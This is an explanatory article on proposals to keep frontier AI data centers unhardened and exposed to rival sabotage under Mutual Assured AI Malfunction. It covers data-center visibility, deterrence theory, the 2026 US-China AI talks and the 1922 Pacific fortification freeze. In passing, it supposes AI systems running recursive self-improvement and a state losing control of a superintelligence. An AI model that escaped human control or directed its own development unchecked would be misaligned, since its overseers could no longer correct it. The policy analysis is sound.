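# Agreements to keep AI projects vulnerable: limits on hardening and hiding data centers

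## What it means to leave an AI project exposed

An agreement to keep AI projects vulnerable would be a form of arms control in which rival powers, in practice the United States and China, promise not to shield their largest AI computing sites from each other. The sites would stay few in number, above ground and in known places, so that either government could stop the other's project if it seemed about to give the other lasting dominance. No two states have signed such an agreement. The best-known precedent for agreed vulnerability is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most defenses against each other's nuclear missiles. Applying the idea to AI draws on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the theory in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals deter each other's bids for AI dominance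 by threatening to sabotage them.

### The frontier data center

Companies train an advanced AI model by running a very long computation on many thousands of specialized chips, which produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Answering users' questions with the finished model takes more chips. These chips, together with the power and networks they need, are commonly called compute, and the compute for the strongest models is in AI data centers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry's hardware, defines an AI data center as one or more buildings, usually within 10 kilometers of each other, that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. The largest, where companies train and run their most capable models, are called frontier data centers.

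In late November 2026, the largest known site by the power of its computing equipment was in New Carlisle, Indiana, with a capacity of 1,037 megawatts. Amazon owns it, and the AI company Anthropic uses it. A site of 1,000 megawatts, or one gigawatt, uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division, ranks second by power at 946 megawatts but first by computing capacity, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Including cooling and other overheads, the 96 sites that Epoch AI follows can draw 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

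Planned sites are larger still. SpaceX wants to build a $50 billion campus near Willcox, Arizona, which Elon Musk named Colossus 3 on 27 November 2026 (Migoya, *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*, 2026). The company has asked for up to 6 gigawatts there (Voltgrid News, *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center*, 2026). In a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College list an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana that would cover thirteen thousand acres. Developers do not always build what they announce, and the Arizona campus still faces a hearing on 9 December, but recent growth makes these plans somewhat more plausible. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a site would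 reach Colossus 3's requested size in about two years.

Such a place is expensive and slow to build. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, costs about $32 billion and takes around two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*; some 3,000 people were working at the site in July 2025. A company in a hurry can build much faster. The first Colossus reportedly went up in 122 days. An attack on a site like this would stop its computation for months or years, but would not erase a copy of the weights kept elsewhere.

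Chips that work on one computation have to exchange data quickly, so engineers mount them close together in cabinets called racks, which concentrates their heat. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips, is a little over two meters tall and covers about half a square meter of floor. It uses more than 100 kilowatts, roughly the demand of a hundred American homes, while a rack in an ordinary data center uses about 10 kilowatts. Moving air cannot carry away that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a stream of water. The water carries it to large machines that release it outdoors, either by evaporation or by blowing air over refrigerated coils.

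Those machines make the site recognizable from above, where they appear as rows of rectangular units with fans on top, around the buildings or on their roofs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* pairs them with two other signs, the long rows of backup generators and the electrical substation, and the three together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or a factory. Analysts can also estimate a site's power from the number and size of the fans. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, every fan 5.5 meters across, and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Where another estimate was available for comparison, theirs was between 77 and 118 percent of it. All of this uses images that anyone can buy. Governments also have their own satellites and sensors, which arms-control treaties call national technical means.

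Smaller data centers are harder to spot from space than the largest ones. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss and could together hold a lot of compute. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside, but Epoch expects this design to become less workable as racks grow hotter. Much of what analysts know about American sites comes from local permits, which other countries may not put online. Photographs also don't show who is using the chips or for what.

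### Deterrence and stability

Deterring a rival means persuading it that an action would leave it worse off than doing nothing. Deterrence by denial does this by making the action likely to fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to securing a car, because cameras and anti-theft devices send the thief to an easier target. Deterrence by punishment leaves the action possible but threatens harm in response. The strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that no defense could save a city from atomic weapons, but that an attacker who expected to lose its own cities would hold back, because "if retaliation is accepted no victory is worth it."

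William Borden, also writing in 1946, noticed that an attacker might destroy the other side's means of punishment by aiming at its bombers instead of its cities. The historical chapter in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) presents the two books as the start of the debate. On this view, a state needs a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. In 1957 a US government panel, the Gaither Committee, concluded that the American force could not count on surviving such an attack. Polaris missile submarines, which planners then thought impossible to find, were part of the remedy.

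In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling explained how fear of a first attack can itself start a war. If striking first brings a large advantage, each side may strike merely because it expects the other to. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, builds on Schelling in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013). He calls a crisis stable when neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Soviet war planning in the 1960s was an example of instability. It relied entirely on striking first, partly because Moscow was convinced that Washington meant to do the same.

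Arms-race stability applies the same test to building weapons. It exists when neither side has reason to enlarge or improve its arsenal out of fear that the other would gain by striking first in a crisis. It was missing in 1962, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a major build-up of long-range forces, partly, Acton thinks, because he worried that the existing ones would not survive. Acton regards crisis stability and arms-race stability as the same phenomenon on different timescales. A state can respond to its own vulnerability by firing within minutes, raising its alert level within hours or building new weapons over years. Neither Acton nor Schelling claimed that exposed weapons cause wars on their own; a political dispute has to bring the two states close to war first.

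These definitions concern nuclear weapons, so applying them to data centers takes some care. Schelling feared a preemptive attack, which is made against an enemy that seems about to strike. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability later. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is preventive, since the AI project it would disable has not yet harmed anyone.

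### Five ways to escape attack

A government could protect its AI project from a rival's attack by burying it. Rock and concrete absorb a blow that would flatten a warehouse, which is why the United States put its Minuteman missiles in hardened silos. Burial is one kind of hardening, which means making a site able to survive attack. Other kinds include armor and strong cyber defense. Burial would only partly solve the problem for a data center, because the chips' heat has to reach the open air, so something would still show at the surface. A buried site would also cost more and take longer to build.

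Active defense, such as interceptor missiles, also counts as hardening, but it stops the weapon before it arrives. It requires no change to the building, and a government can add it years after the site opens. It is also hard for outsiders to tell what it protects, since an air-defense battery near a data center may be there for the data center or for a nearby city or airfield.

Dispersal spreads computing over many sites so that a few strikes can't stop it. The US Air Force did this with bombers in August 1978, moving planes away from five bases when two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. AI companies have had reasons to concentrate their computing instead, since linking distant sites for a single training run adds points of failure. Epoch AI expected training in one place to remain the norm for about two years, but said this was far from clear because a company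 that spreads out its chips can use spare electricity wherever it finds some. A rival that saw a project disperse therefore could not tell whether it was doing so to save money or to prepare for war.

Concealment means hiding where a site is, what it does or that it exists. A missile submarine hides only its position, since everyone knows that it is at sea and what it carries. A gigawatt data center is hard to hide because thousands of builders know the address and the cooling equipment is in plain view, but its purpose is easy to keep secret. AI companies rent much of their compute from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for any given building are often secret. A government that wanted to hide a dangerous training run might therefore be able to do it in a well-known data center, through a tenant that attracts no attention.

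A state can also leave its data centers unchanged and announce that it would answer an attack on them with devastating retaliation, perhaps nuclear. This threat deters by punishment, whereas burial, interceptors, dispersal and concealment work by denial, and satellites cannot measure it. Something like this threat already exists without any announcement. Vogt and Kollars observe in their Modern War Institute essay that sites within the borders of a country like the United States or China have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks.

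A rival might doubt a threat to answer an attack on a data center with nuclear weapons, especially if the attack was a quiet cyberattack that killed nobody. Some Cold War analysts had the same doubt about Europe. Schelling recalls in the foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume that, once both superpowers had secure second strikes, these analysts worried about "too much stability". They thought the Soviet Union might attack Western Europe, trusting that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons for fear of retaliation. But if a rival does believe the threat, a data center in an open field is as safe as one under a mountain. An agreement that governed only construction would still let a state protect its data centers by threatening nuclear retaliation.

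### Why promise not to protect it

States normally guard what they value, so an agreement to leave data centers exposed needs a reason. The usual advice is to defend them. Vogt and Kollars, for example, describe data centers as large, fixed and costly targets and conclude that military planners must think about how to defend them.

The Cold War offers a loose precedent for keeping AI projects vulnerable. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, told the Senate that the United States was building retaliatory forces no attack could destroy, and that he was pleased the Soviets were doing the same. Some senators asked why anyone would not prefer an enemy open to attack. McNamara answered that Soviet leaders would never consider attacking unless they believed they were vulnerable to a preventive or preemptive strike. An opponent that feels safe from such a strike can wait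 instead of attacking first. The same reasoning counted against missile defenses, because a state that struck first could use them to stop the few missiles its victim had left. So the two superpowers protected their retaliatory weapons and, for the most part, left their people open to retaliation.

A limit on protecting AI sites fits this pattern badly. Cities stayed exposed so that each side could retaliate after an attack, whereas a data center would stay exposed so that a rival could destroy it before its owner finished the work. McNamara wanted Moscow to stop fearing that kind of preemptive attack. The limit would also rule out slow responses to vulnerability, such as burying or dispersing data centers, while leaving fast ones available. In the limit's favor, destroying a data center would leave its owner's nuclear second-strike capability intact, so a government has less to lose by waiting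 than it would if its missiles were the target.

A government could have reason to leave its own AI project exposed if its rival promised to do the same. Each would give up the safety of its own project for the power to stop the other's, which is worthwhile if it fears the rival's success more than it values protecting its own project. The two governments may judge this differently. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, by Epoch AI's estimate. If that gap is typical, the United States would be exposing far more than China, in return for the power to stop projects that worry it less. The country with more computing capacity would therefore have more reason than its rival to refuse the agreement, and less reason to propose it.

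## The 2025 proposal for understandings against hardening

The argument for leaving AI projects exposed begins with what a government would fear if a rival pulled far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had such a system, it could use it to speed up all its other military research. That state might learn to locate a rival's missile submarines, or build a missile defense good enough to stop the rival from retaliating, and nuclear deterrence would then protect no other country. They call this outcome a strategic monopoly. The rival also has reason to fear that the state will lose control of its superintelligence, which would endanger every country.

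They think the most likely route to either outcome is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. In their example, one AI that does world-class research at about 100 times human speed is copied 10,000 times, which in theory equals the labor of a million researchers. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a year would bring a decade's worth of development, and a lead of a few months could become too large for anyone to close.

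They argue that a government faced with that prospect would sabotage the project before it finished. They cite two Cold War precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack took place, so the examples are better evidence that people will consider prevention than that governments will attempt it.

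The paper ranks the possible attacks by severity on an escalation ladder. The lowest step is espionage. The next is covert sabotage, which includes degrading a training run or stealing model weights. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them come third, and physical attacks on the same places come fourth. The highest step is broader hostilities, in which a state attacks many data centers at once or threatens things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want both sides to know the ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They deny advocating attacks, although some critics charge that the theory encourages first strikes.

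According to the 2025 proposal, all this is feasible because the largest data centers are above ground, where nobody can currently defend them from hypersonic missiles. Burying them would cost far more and take years longer, and a rival could sabotage the project during construction or threaten other assets before the site opened. The standoff would therefore arise without negotiation, and governments would only have to recognize that they were in it.

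### One sentence on fortification

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the standoff needs no treaty but could still break down. Citing the ABM Treaty, they argue that fortified data centers could upset deterrence based on sabotage, just as missile defenses threatened nuclear deterrence. They consider fortifying a very large site prohibitively expensive and unwise, but a state could cause alarm without doing it, because "rumors alone can spark fears" that it is preparing a reckless bid for dominance. A rival that believed the rumor would have reason to act early, while the site was still exposed.

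They propose their remedy in a single sentence: "Formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications help keep the standoff steady." They do not say which states would take part, how large a data center would have to be, whether interceptors or cyber defenses count as fortification, or what should happen after a breach. They say more about other measures. They want data centers built in remote places, so that an attack would spare cities, and inspections that would let a rival tell a destabilizing project from an ordinary consumer service. They suggest that AI systems could eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets.

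The paper also dismisses a treaty to halt AI development, arguing that it would be toothless without verification and that some states would break it without the threat of force. A ban on fortification would be easier to verify, since a large excavation is more visible than a training run. Enforcing it would be awkward, however, because the ban would rely on the threat of sabotage, which a finished bunker would weaken. A state that discovered a violation would therefore have to respond before construction ended.

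A longer version of the idea appears in a reader's comment below Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique from two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The commenter, who defends the theory, says AI projects are vulnerable now and asks what states should do as that changes, for instance if training comes to need less compute in one place. States that preferred mutual vulnerability might agree to centralize their compute anyway, disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is doing, and promise not to harden it in various ways. Some of these limits would need both sides to agree, but a state could impose others without consent by threatening to sabotage any project that tried to build a large underground data center.

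The commenter does not work out which limits could be enforced by threat and which would have to be negotiated. A ban on bunkers seems the best candidate for a threat, because a bunker is distinctive and takes long enough to build that a rival has time to object. A limit on dispersal is a poor candidate, because a rival could not plausibly attack a company for adding its tenth medium-sized building. Governments would probably have to negotiate a promise to keep compute concentrated. The commenter calls a threat of all-out retaliation against sabotage "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilizing, but does not propose a rule against it.

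Barnett and Scher (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development, raise a similar possibility in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They ask whether states could prohibit data centers in bunkers or on submarines, and whether tracking the location of all AI chips from an early date would make secret sites less likely. They think early agreements against secrecy may be critical because, without them, countries may never be able to trust that a rival has no hidden project. But they mention the prohibition only as an example within one of about 400 research questions and do not develop it.

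### Whether the threat would work

A promise to stay vulnerable means little unless the other side could and would exploit the vulnerability. Wildeford and Delaney doubt both conditions. In nuclear deterrence, missiles in the air are an unmistakable reason to retaliate, whereas an AI project can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A rival might also watch a data center closely and still be unable to judge how dangerous its AI is.

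They are no more confident about the sabotage. A company could rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training elsewhere, and a determined military project might already be in hardened sites. The attacker would also have to fear the response. The US government declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

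Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its AI projects, hides their progress and commits in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a regime of sabotage without well-coordinated red lines (thresholds that a rival must not cross). It would also keep open the chance of a decisive American victory. An understanding against hardening would rule out much of this strategy, so a government that found the strategy attractive would have little reason to sign.

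In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably only delay a rival's AI project, whereas MAIM needs deterrence by denial, in which the rival expects its project to fail. Developers monitor training runs closely and can return to a copy saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, American and Chinese players have often sabotaged each other's projects and slowed both, but Abecassis has not yet seen a game in which sabotage stopped AI development. Abecassis concedes that this is a limited sample, and the results depend partly on what the games' designers assume about sabotage.

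A delay might not deter a government that expected to dominate the world once the delay ended. Abecassis argues that to deter such a government, a state would probably have to threaten harm well beyond the AI project. That would be deterrence by punishment, and it would carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Abecassis also objects that the argument is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but without inspections a state cannot tell when the rival has crossed the line that would justify sabotage. Abecassis proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at the concentration of compute that frontier AI requires. States could monitor these more easily, but the earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits. This proposal conflicts with the commenter's, because gathering a large amount of compute in one place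 could itself violate Abecassis's rule, while under an agreement to stay vulnerable, states would have to keep their compute concentrated.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered the critics in September 2025. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) proposes the intelligence recursion as a red line. They argue that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation on its own, and that most projections leave months or years between that point and superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid.

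The power grid is an imperfect comparison. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so only the threshold for retaliation is vague. But if a laboratory automated its research gradually, a rival might not be sure that anything had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on inspections and continuing talks to settle such doubts. If those failed, the rival could use early, limited sabotage to show the other side that it had crossed a line.

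They reply to the objection about delay that the theory can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence, because it only has to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. They also reject much of the comparison with nuclear retaliation, because sabotage is preventive and the fear of it could deter even if the victim would never learn who was responsible. A rival that continued anyway would have to spend heavily on hardening, leaving less for research. If it fortified its projects while refusing talks and inspections, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could justifiably consider stronger measures.

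This last argument gives a limit on hardening another purpose. The 2025 paper proposed one to prevent false alarms, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja treat fortification as evidence of what a state intends. That evidence is reliable only if peaceful projects have no reason to protect themselves. But governments also guard valuable sites against terrorists and third countries, and companies may spread out their data centers to save money. A written limit could help by specifying which kinds of protection the two sides would treat as hostile.

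### Delaney's estimate

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney later restated the theory as three premises and gave each a probability. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises hold. For simplicity, Delaney also assumes that the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

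| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar | about 70% |
| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a third world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that the dynamics of MAIM slow AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly much longer. The estimate does not cover whether the standoff would last, which Delaney treats as a separate question that depends on verification, or whether states would agree to leave their data centers exposed.

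The description does not quite match the arithmetic, because the premise about Chinese attacks already includes a six-month delay. The chance of such a delay is therefore 42 percent before accounting for the American response. The 25 percent is better understood as the chance that China's attacks cause a serious delay and the United States then backs down. Delaney also notes that the premises affect each other, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce American retaliation. And if the United States expected both that China would attack and that it would itself back down, it might choose not to race.

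Much of the uncertainty is about perception. Influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so China might not recognize the threat in time. It might also expect to copy American advances quickly enough to avoid falling far behind. Using its long-range missiles would be dangerous, because the United States apparently could not know that an incoming missile carried no nuclear warhead. The United States might also mistake a Chinese threat for a bluff, since many of China's past "final warnings" led to little action. However, Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and that China might offer to restrain its own AI projects in return.

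Hardening affects both the chance that an attack would work and the chance that the United States would back down. Delaney lists underground data centers and distributed training among the ways American development could continue under attack. If these measures halved the chance of a successful Chinese attack, for example, the overall figure would fall to about 13 percent. These numbers are one researcher's judgments, so they are more useful for comparing the premises than for forecasting. Delaney says that people who want the United States to race should support hardening data centers in advance, while those who prefer MAIM should want data centers in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure.

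### The US-China talks of 2026

No government appears to have taken up the idea of limiting hardening. The most obvious place to raise it would be the AI talks between the United States and China, which have dealt with other matters. According to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), the September talks were to be the two countries' first official talks devoted only to AI since Donald Trump returned to office. Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington later that month. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but it produced two commitments.

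The U.S. and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House had said the leaders agreed on the American term. A treaty on hardening would have to define terms that are much more difficult, such as what counts as an AI data center and what counts as protecting one.

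In mid-November the channel was still under development, and the governments also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has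 explained how that would work.

None of these announced commitments concerns where the two countries build their data centers or how they protect them. One government could perhaps use the incident channel to ask about a suspicious excavation, but the channel is planned for serious incidents involving each country's models. The two countries also still disagree over American export controls on AI chips, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. BigGo Finance reported that Washington tightened those controls shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Export controls let the United States slow China's AI projects without China's consent and without leaving its own projects vulnerable.

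## The 1922 freeze on Pacific fortifications

Rival powers have agreed before not to fortify places that each might want to attack. On 6 February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end a battleship-building race. In Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to strengthen most of their island bases in the Pacific. The freeze lasted until the end of 1936. By the end of 1941, Japan had captured Guam and invaded the Philippines, two American possessions that the freeze had covered.

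### What the three powers froze

The treaty's text appears in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the US government's published diplomatic papers. Article XIX set out the freeze by territory:

| Power | Frozen | Outside the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Pacific islands, including the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians | Hawaii; other islands close to the mainland, Alaska or the Panama Canal Zone |
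| British Empire | Hong Kong; Pacific islands east of 110° east longitude | Singapore, which lies west of that line; Australia and its territories; New Zealand; islands close to Canada |
| Japan | The Kuriles, Bonins, Amami-Oshima, Ryukyus, Formosa (now Taiwan) and Pescadores; any Pacific islands acquired later | The main home islands |

The exemption for Hawaii let the United States continue to develop Pearl Harbor. The article never named Singapore, which lies near 104° east, but excluded it with a line of longitude. In *Some Effects of the Washington Conference on American Naval Strategy* (1923), a confidential lecture to Army officers, Captain F. H. Schofield of the US Navy said that the British Admiralty had decided in June 1921, months before the conference opened, to develop a base at Singapore. Nobody at the conference discussed freezing it, although Schofield thought that it fell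 well within the principle of Article XIX.

Elsewhere the three powers had to maintain the "status quo", which the article defined as building no new fortifications or naval bases, not expanding existing facilities for repairing and maintaining warships, and not adding to coast defenses. They could still repair and replace worn-out weapons and equipment as was customary in peacetime. The ban on expanding repair facilities mattered a great deal to a battle fleet, because a harbor with guns but no large dry dock can shelter a damaged battleship but can't return it to service.

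The article did not limit mobile forces. Schofield found nothing in the treaty to stop the United States from keeping unlimited numbers of submarines and aircraft in the Philippines, and hoped it would gradually send more. The United States could also enlarge the garrison. A government could therefore make an island covered by the freeze harder to capture without breaking the agreement, but could not turn it into a base for its main fleet.

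### Fewer battleships for weaker bases

The treaty's main limits applied to capital ships, the large, heavily gunned warships that navies then considered decisive. The United States and Britain could each eventually have up to 525,000 tons of them, and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan had asked for seven tons for every ten American tons. It accepted six in return for the freeze on bases, according to *The Beginnings of Pacific Strategy*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the Second World War.

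The American opening proposal had not mentioned fortifications. Rumors that Japan was raising the subject began in the first week of the conference, according to an April 1922 critique that Teaching American History reprints as *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*. The critique, written from an American naval viewpoint, argues that the bases had been Japan's real objective all along and that the quarrel over a ratio of six or seven was a distraction. Japan also needed a cheaper navy. By the same account, it was spending nearly half of its national revenue on the fleet, while the United States spent less than a tenth.

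A war over the Philippines or China would take place near Japan, where a fleet with three-fifths of its opponent's strength would be in a better position than if the two met at full strength in the middle of the ocean. Hawaii is 2,100 miles from San Francisco, Guam is 3,300 miles beyond Hawaii, and Manila is 1,500 miles beyond Guam. Japan's home naval bases were less than 1,400 miles from Guam. The critic estimated that an American battle fleet with no base west of Hawaii would be powerless more than about 2,000 miles past Hawaii, 1,300 miles short of Guam. Adding battleships would not help, because each one would have the same limited range.

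The United States would therefore have to secure a large harbor before it could challenge the Japanese fleet. Schofield calculated that the American fleet and its supply ships would number at least 600 vessels and would fill a circle 40 miles across when cruising in hostile waters. If Japanese troops already held the suitable harbors, American battleships would have to fight an army on shore first, and Schofield warned that the United States might lose its advantage in capital ships in that fight.

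The advantage was small. Under the treaty's lists of ships, the United States kept 18 capital ships and Japan kept 10, so the loss or absence of eight American ships would make the fleets equal in number. Some would be needed to protect a supply line thousands of miles long. Others would be away for repairs, and Schofield thought there would be no real naval base nearer to the Philippines than San Francisco. Pearl Harbor would have docks and workshops but no protected anchorage large enough for the fleet. A battleship damaged off Manila would therefore have to sail about 6,900 miles to San Francisco by way of Hawaii, while a Japanese ship could reach a home dockyard after a fraction of that distance.

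The same distances protected California. The critic thought an American fleet with proper facilities in Hawaii could defend the West Coast against anything more than raids. Each country could feel fairly safe at home, and most of the risk fell on the American and British outposts in between. Japan left its outlying islands unfortified too, but they were close to its fleet. In the 1972 bargain, by contrast, both superpowers accepted the same kind of exposure.

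Japan promised to stay at three-fifths of American strength, which spared the United States from having to outbuild it. Schofield overlooked this when he complained that the United States had given up its new battleships and its right to build bases, "but no one gave us anything." In return for Japan's promise, the Americans mostly gave up a plan. In 1908 the Joint Board, a committee of senior Army and Navy officers, had chosen Pearl Harbor over the Philippines for the main Pacific base, and Guam's harbor was still undeveloped. In December 1919 the board recommended a first-class base and strong defenses for Guam, but the treaty stopped that project before it began.

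Competition also moved to weapons that the treaty did not limit. Schofield reported that Japan made its cruisers and submarines larger right after the conference so that they could travel farther, which was sensible because both sides were short of bases. By 1923 Japan had 178,900 tons of modern cruisers built or planned, compared with 76,500 tons for the United States. The powers did not limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines until the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

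### Suspicion without inspection

The governments had to tell one another when they began and finished a new battleship or aircraft carrier, and how large it was. They did not have to report work on bases, and they had no right to inspect one another's islands. Each government had to judge the others' compliance from whatever its diplomats, spies and naval officers could learn.

This was easy in the American case, because Congress voted on naval construction in public. When the House of Representatives rejected money for Guam in 1939, a small New Zealand newspaper printed the result two days later. Japan was much harder to watch, and foreign suspicion centered on islands that Article XIX did not list. These were the Marianas (apart from Guam), Carolines, Marshalls and Palaus, former German colonies that Japan governed under a mandate from the League of Nations. They lay along the route from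 Hawaii to the Philippines. The League's Covenant, its founding agreement, prohibited fortifications and military or naval bases there.

The prohibition was vague. As King notes in *The Islands of the Japanese Mandate in 1937*, the mandate did not define "fortifications" or "military or naval bases", and many harbor works that helped trade could also serve a navy. Japan agreed in 1922 to admit American commercial ships, but its complicated port regulations kept most foreign shipping out. King thinks the regulations were probably meant to protect Japanese businesses from competition. They also prevented other countries from seeing what Japan was building, so the United States turned to espionage. Its agents questioned travelers and, in the 1920s, went to the islands posing as merchants or scientists. One of the best, the naturalist Hans Hornbostel, reported what seemed to be unusually large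 deliveries of oil and gasoline on Saipan, though these could have had an innocent explanation.

Official inquiries achieved little more. In October 1935 the League's Mandates Commission examined a Japanese diplomat, who denied that the islands were fortified and evaded questions about their strategic value, according to the Press Association's *No Fortifications*. The US government had asked four times to send a single naval vessel to the islands, and Japan had politely refused each time. Yet the State Department told a Senate committee in 1939 that it had never raised any question with Japan about its obligations there. The department kept this correspondence secret at the time, but it appears in *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, a history by the committee's chairman (Walsh, 1944).

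Historians have since found that the suspicions were mostly premature. King, who surveys their work, reports no evidence that Japan had broken the ban on fortification by 1937. But Mark Peattie, a historian of the Japanese mandate, found that control over the design and location of new facilities passed steadily from civilian officials to the navy between 1934 and 1937. The archaeologist D. Colt Denfeld examined sites such as Aslito Airfield on Saipan, where work began in 1934, and found that most of the buildings were bombproof and that some were for tasks such as assembling torpedoes. That suggests military intentions while the Washington treaty was still in force, although buildings added later are weaker evidence of why work on an airfield began.

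The evidence for the last two years before the war is much stronger. According to *Japanese Defenses in the Marshalls*, another chapter of the Army's official history, Japan was fortifying the islands as fast as conditions allowed from 1940. That year its navy set aside about $1.1 million for "lighthouses", a category that included barracks, ammunition stores and command posts, so an outsider reading the budget would not have seen the military construction. Years of secrecy had also made foreign governments suspicious of ordinary harbor works, so they could not clearly tell when Japan began to cheat.

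### Guam and the Philippines after the treaty

The treaty was to run until at least 31 December 1936, and any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty expired on the earliest possible date. From January 1937 the United States could legally fortify Guam and the Philippines. Japan was still banned from fortifying its mandated islands after leaving the League in 1935, but the League had no power to enforce the ban.

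The United States was slow to use its freedom to fortify its Pacific islands. Congress did not ask for a study of the navy's need for new bases until 1938. A board led by Admiral Arthur Hepburn reported that December that Guam was "practically defenseless against determined attack" by a major power in the western Pacific. The board thought a strong air and submarine base there would make any attack on the Philippines precarious. The navy then asked for only $5 million, to build a breakwater, dredge the harbor and provide ramps and parking for seaplanes. Admiral William Leahy, the Chief of Naval Operations, told the Senate committee that making the island difficult to capture would cost about $80 million, and that a base able to hold out indefinitely would cost about $200 million.

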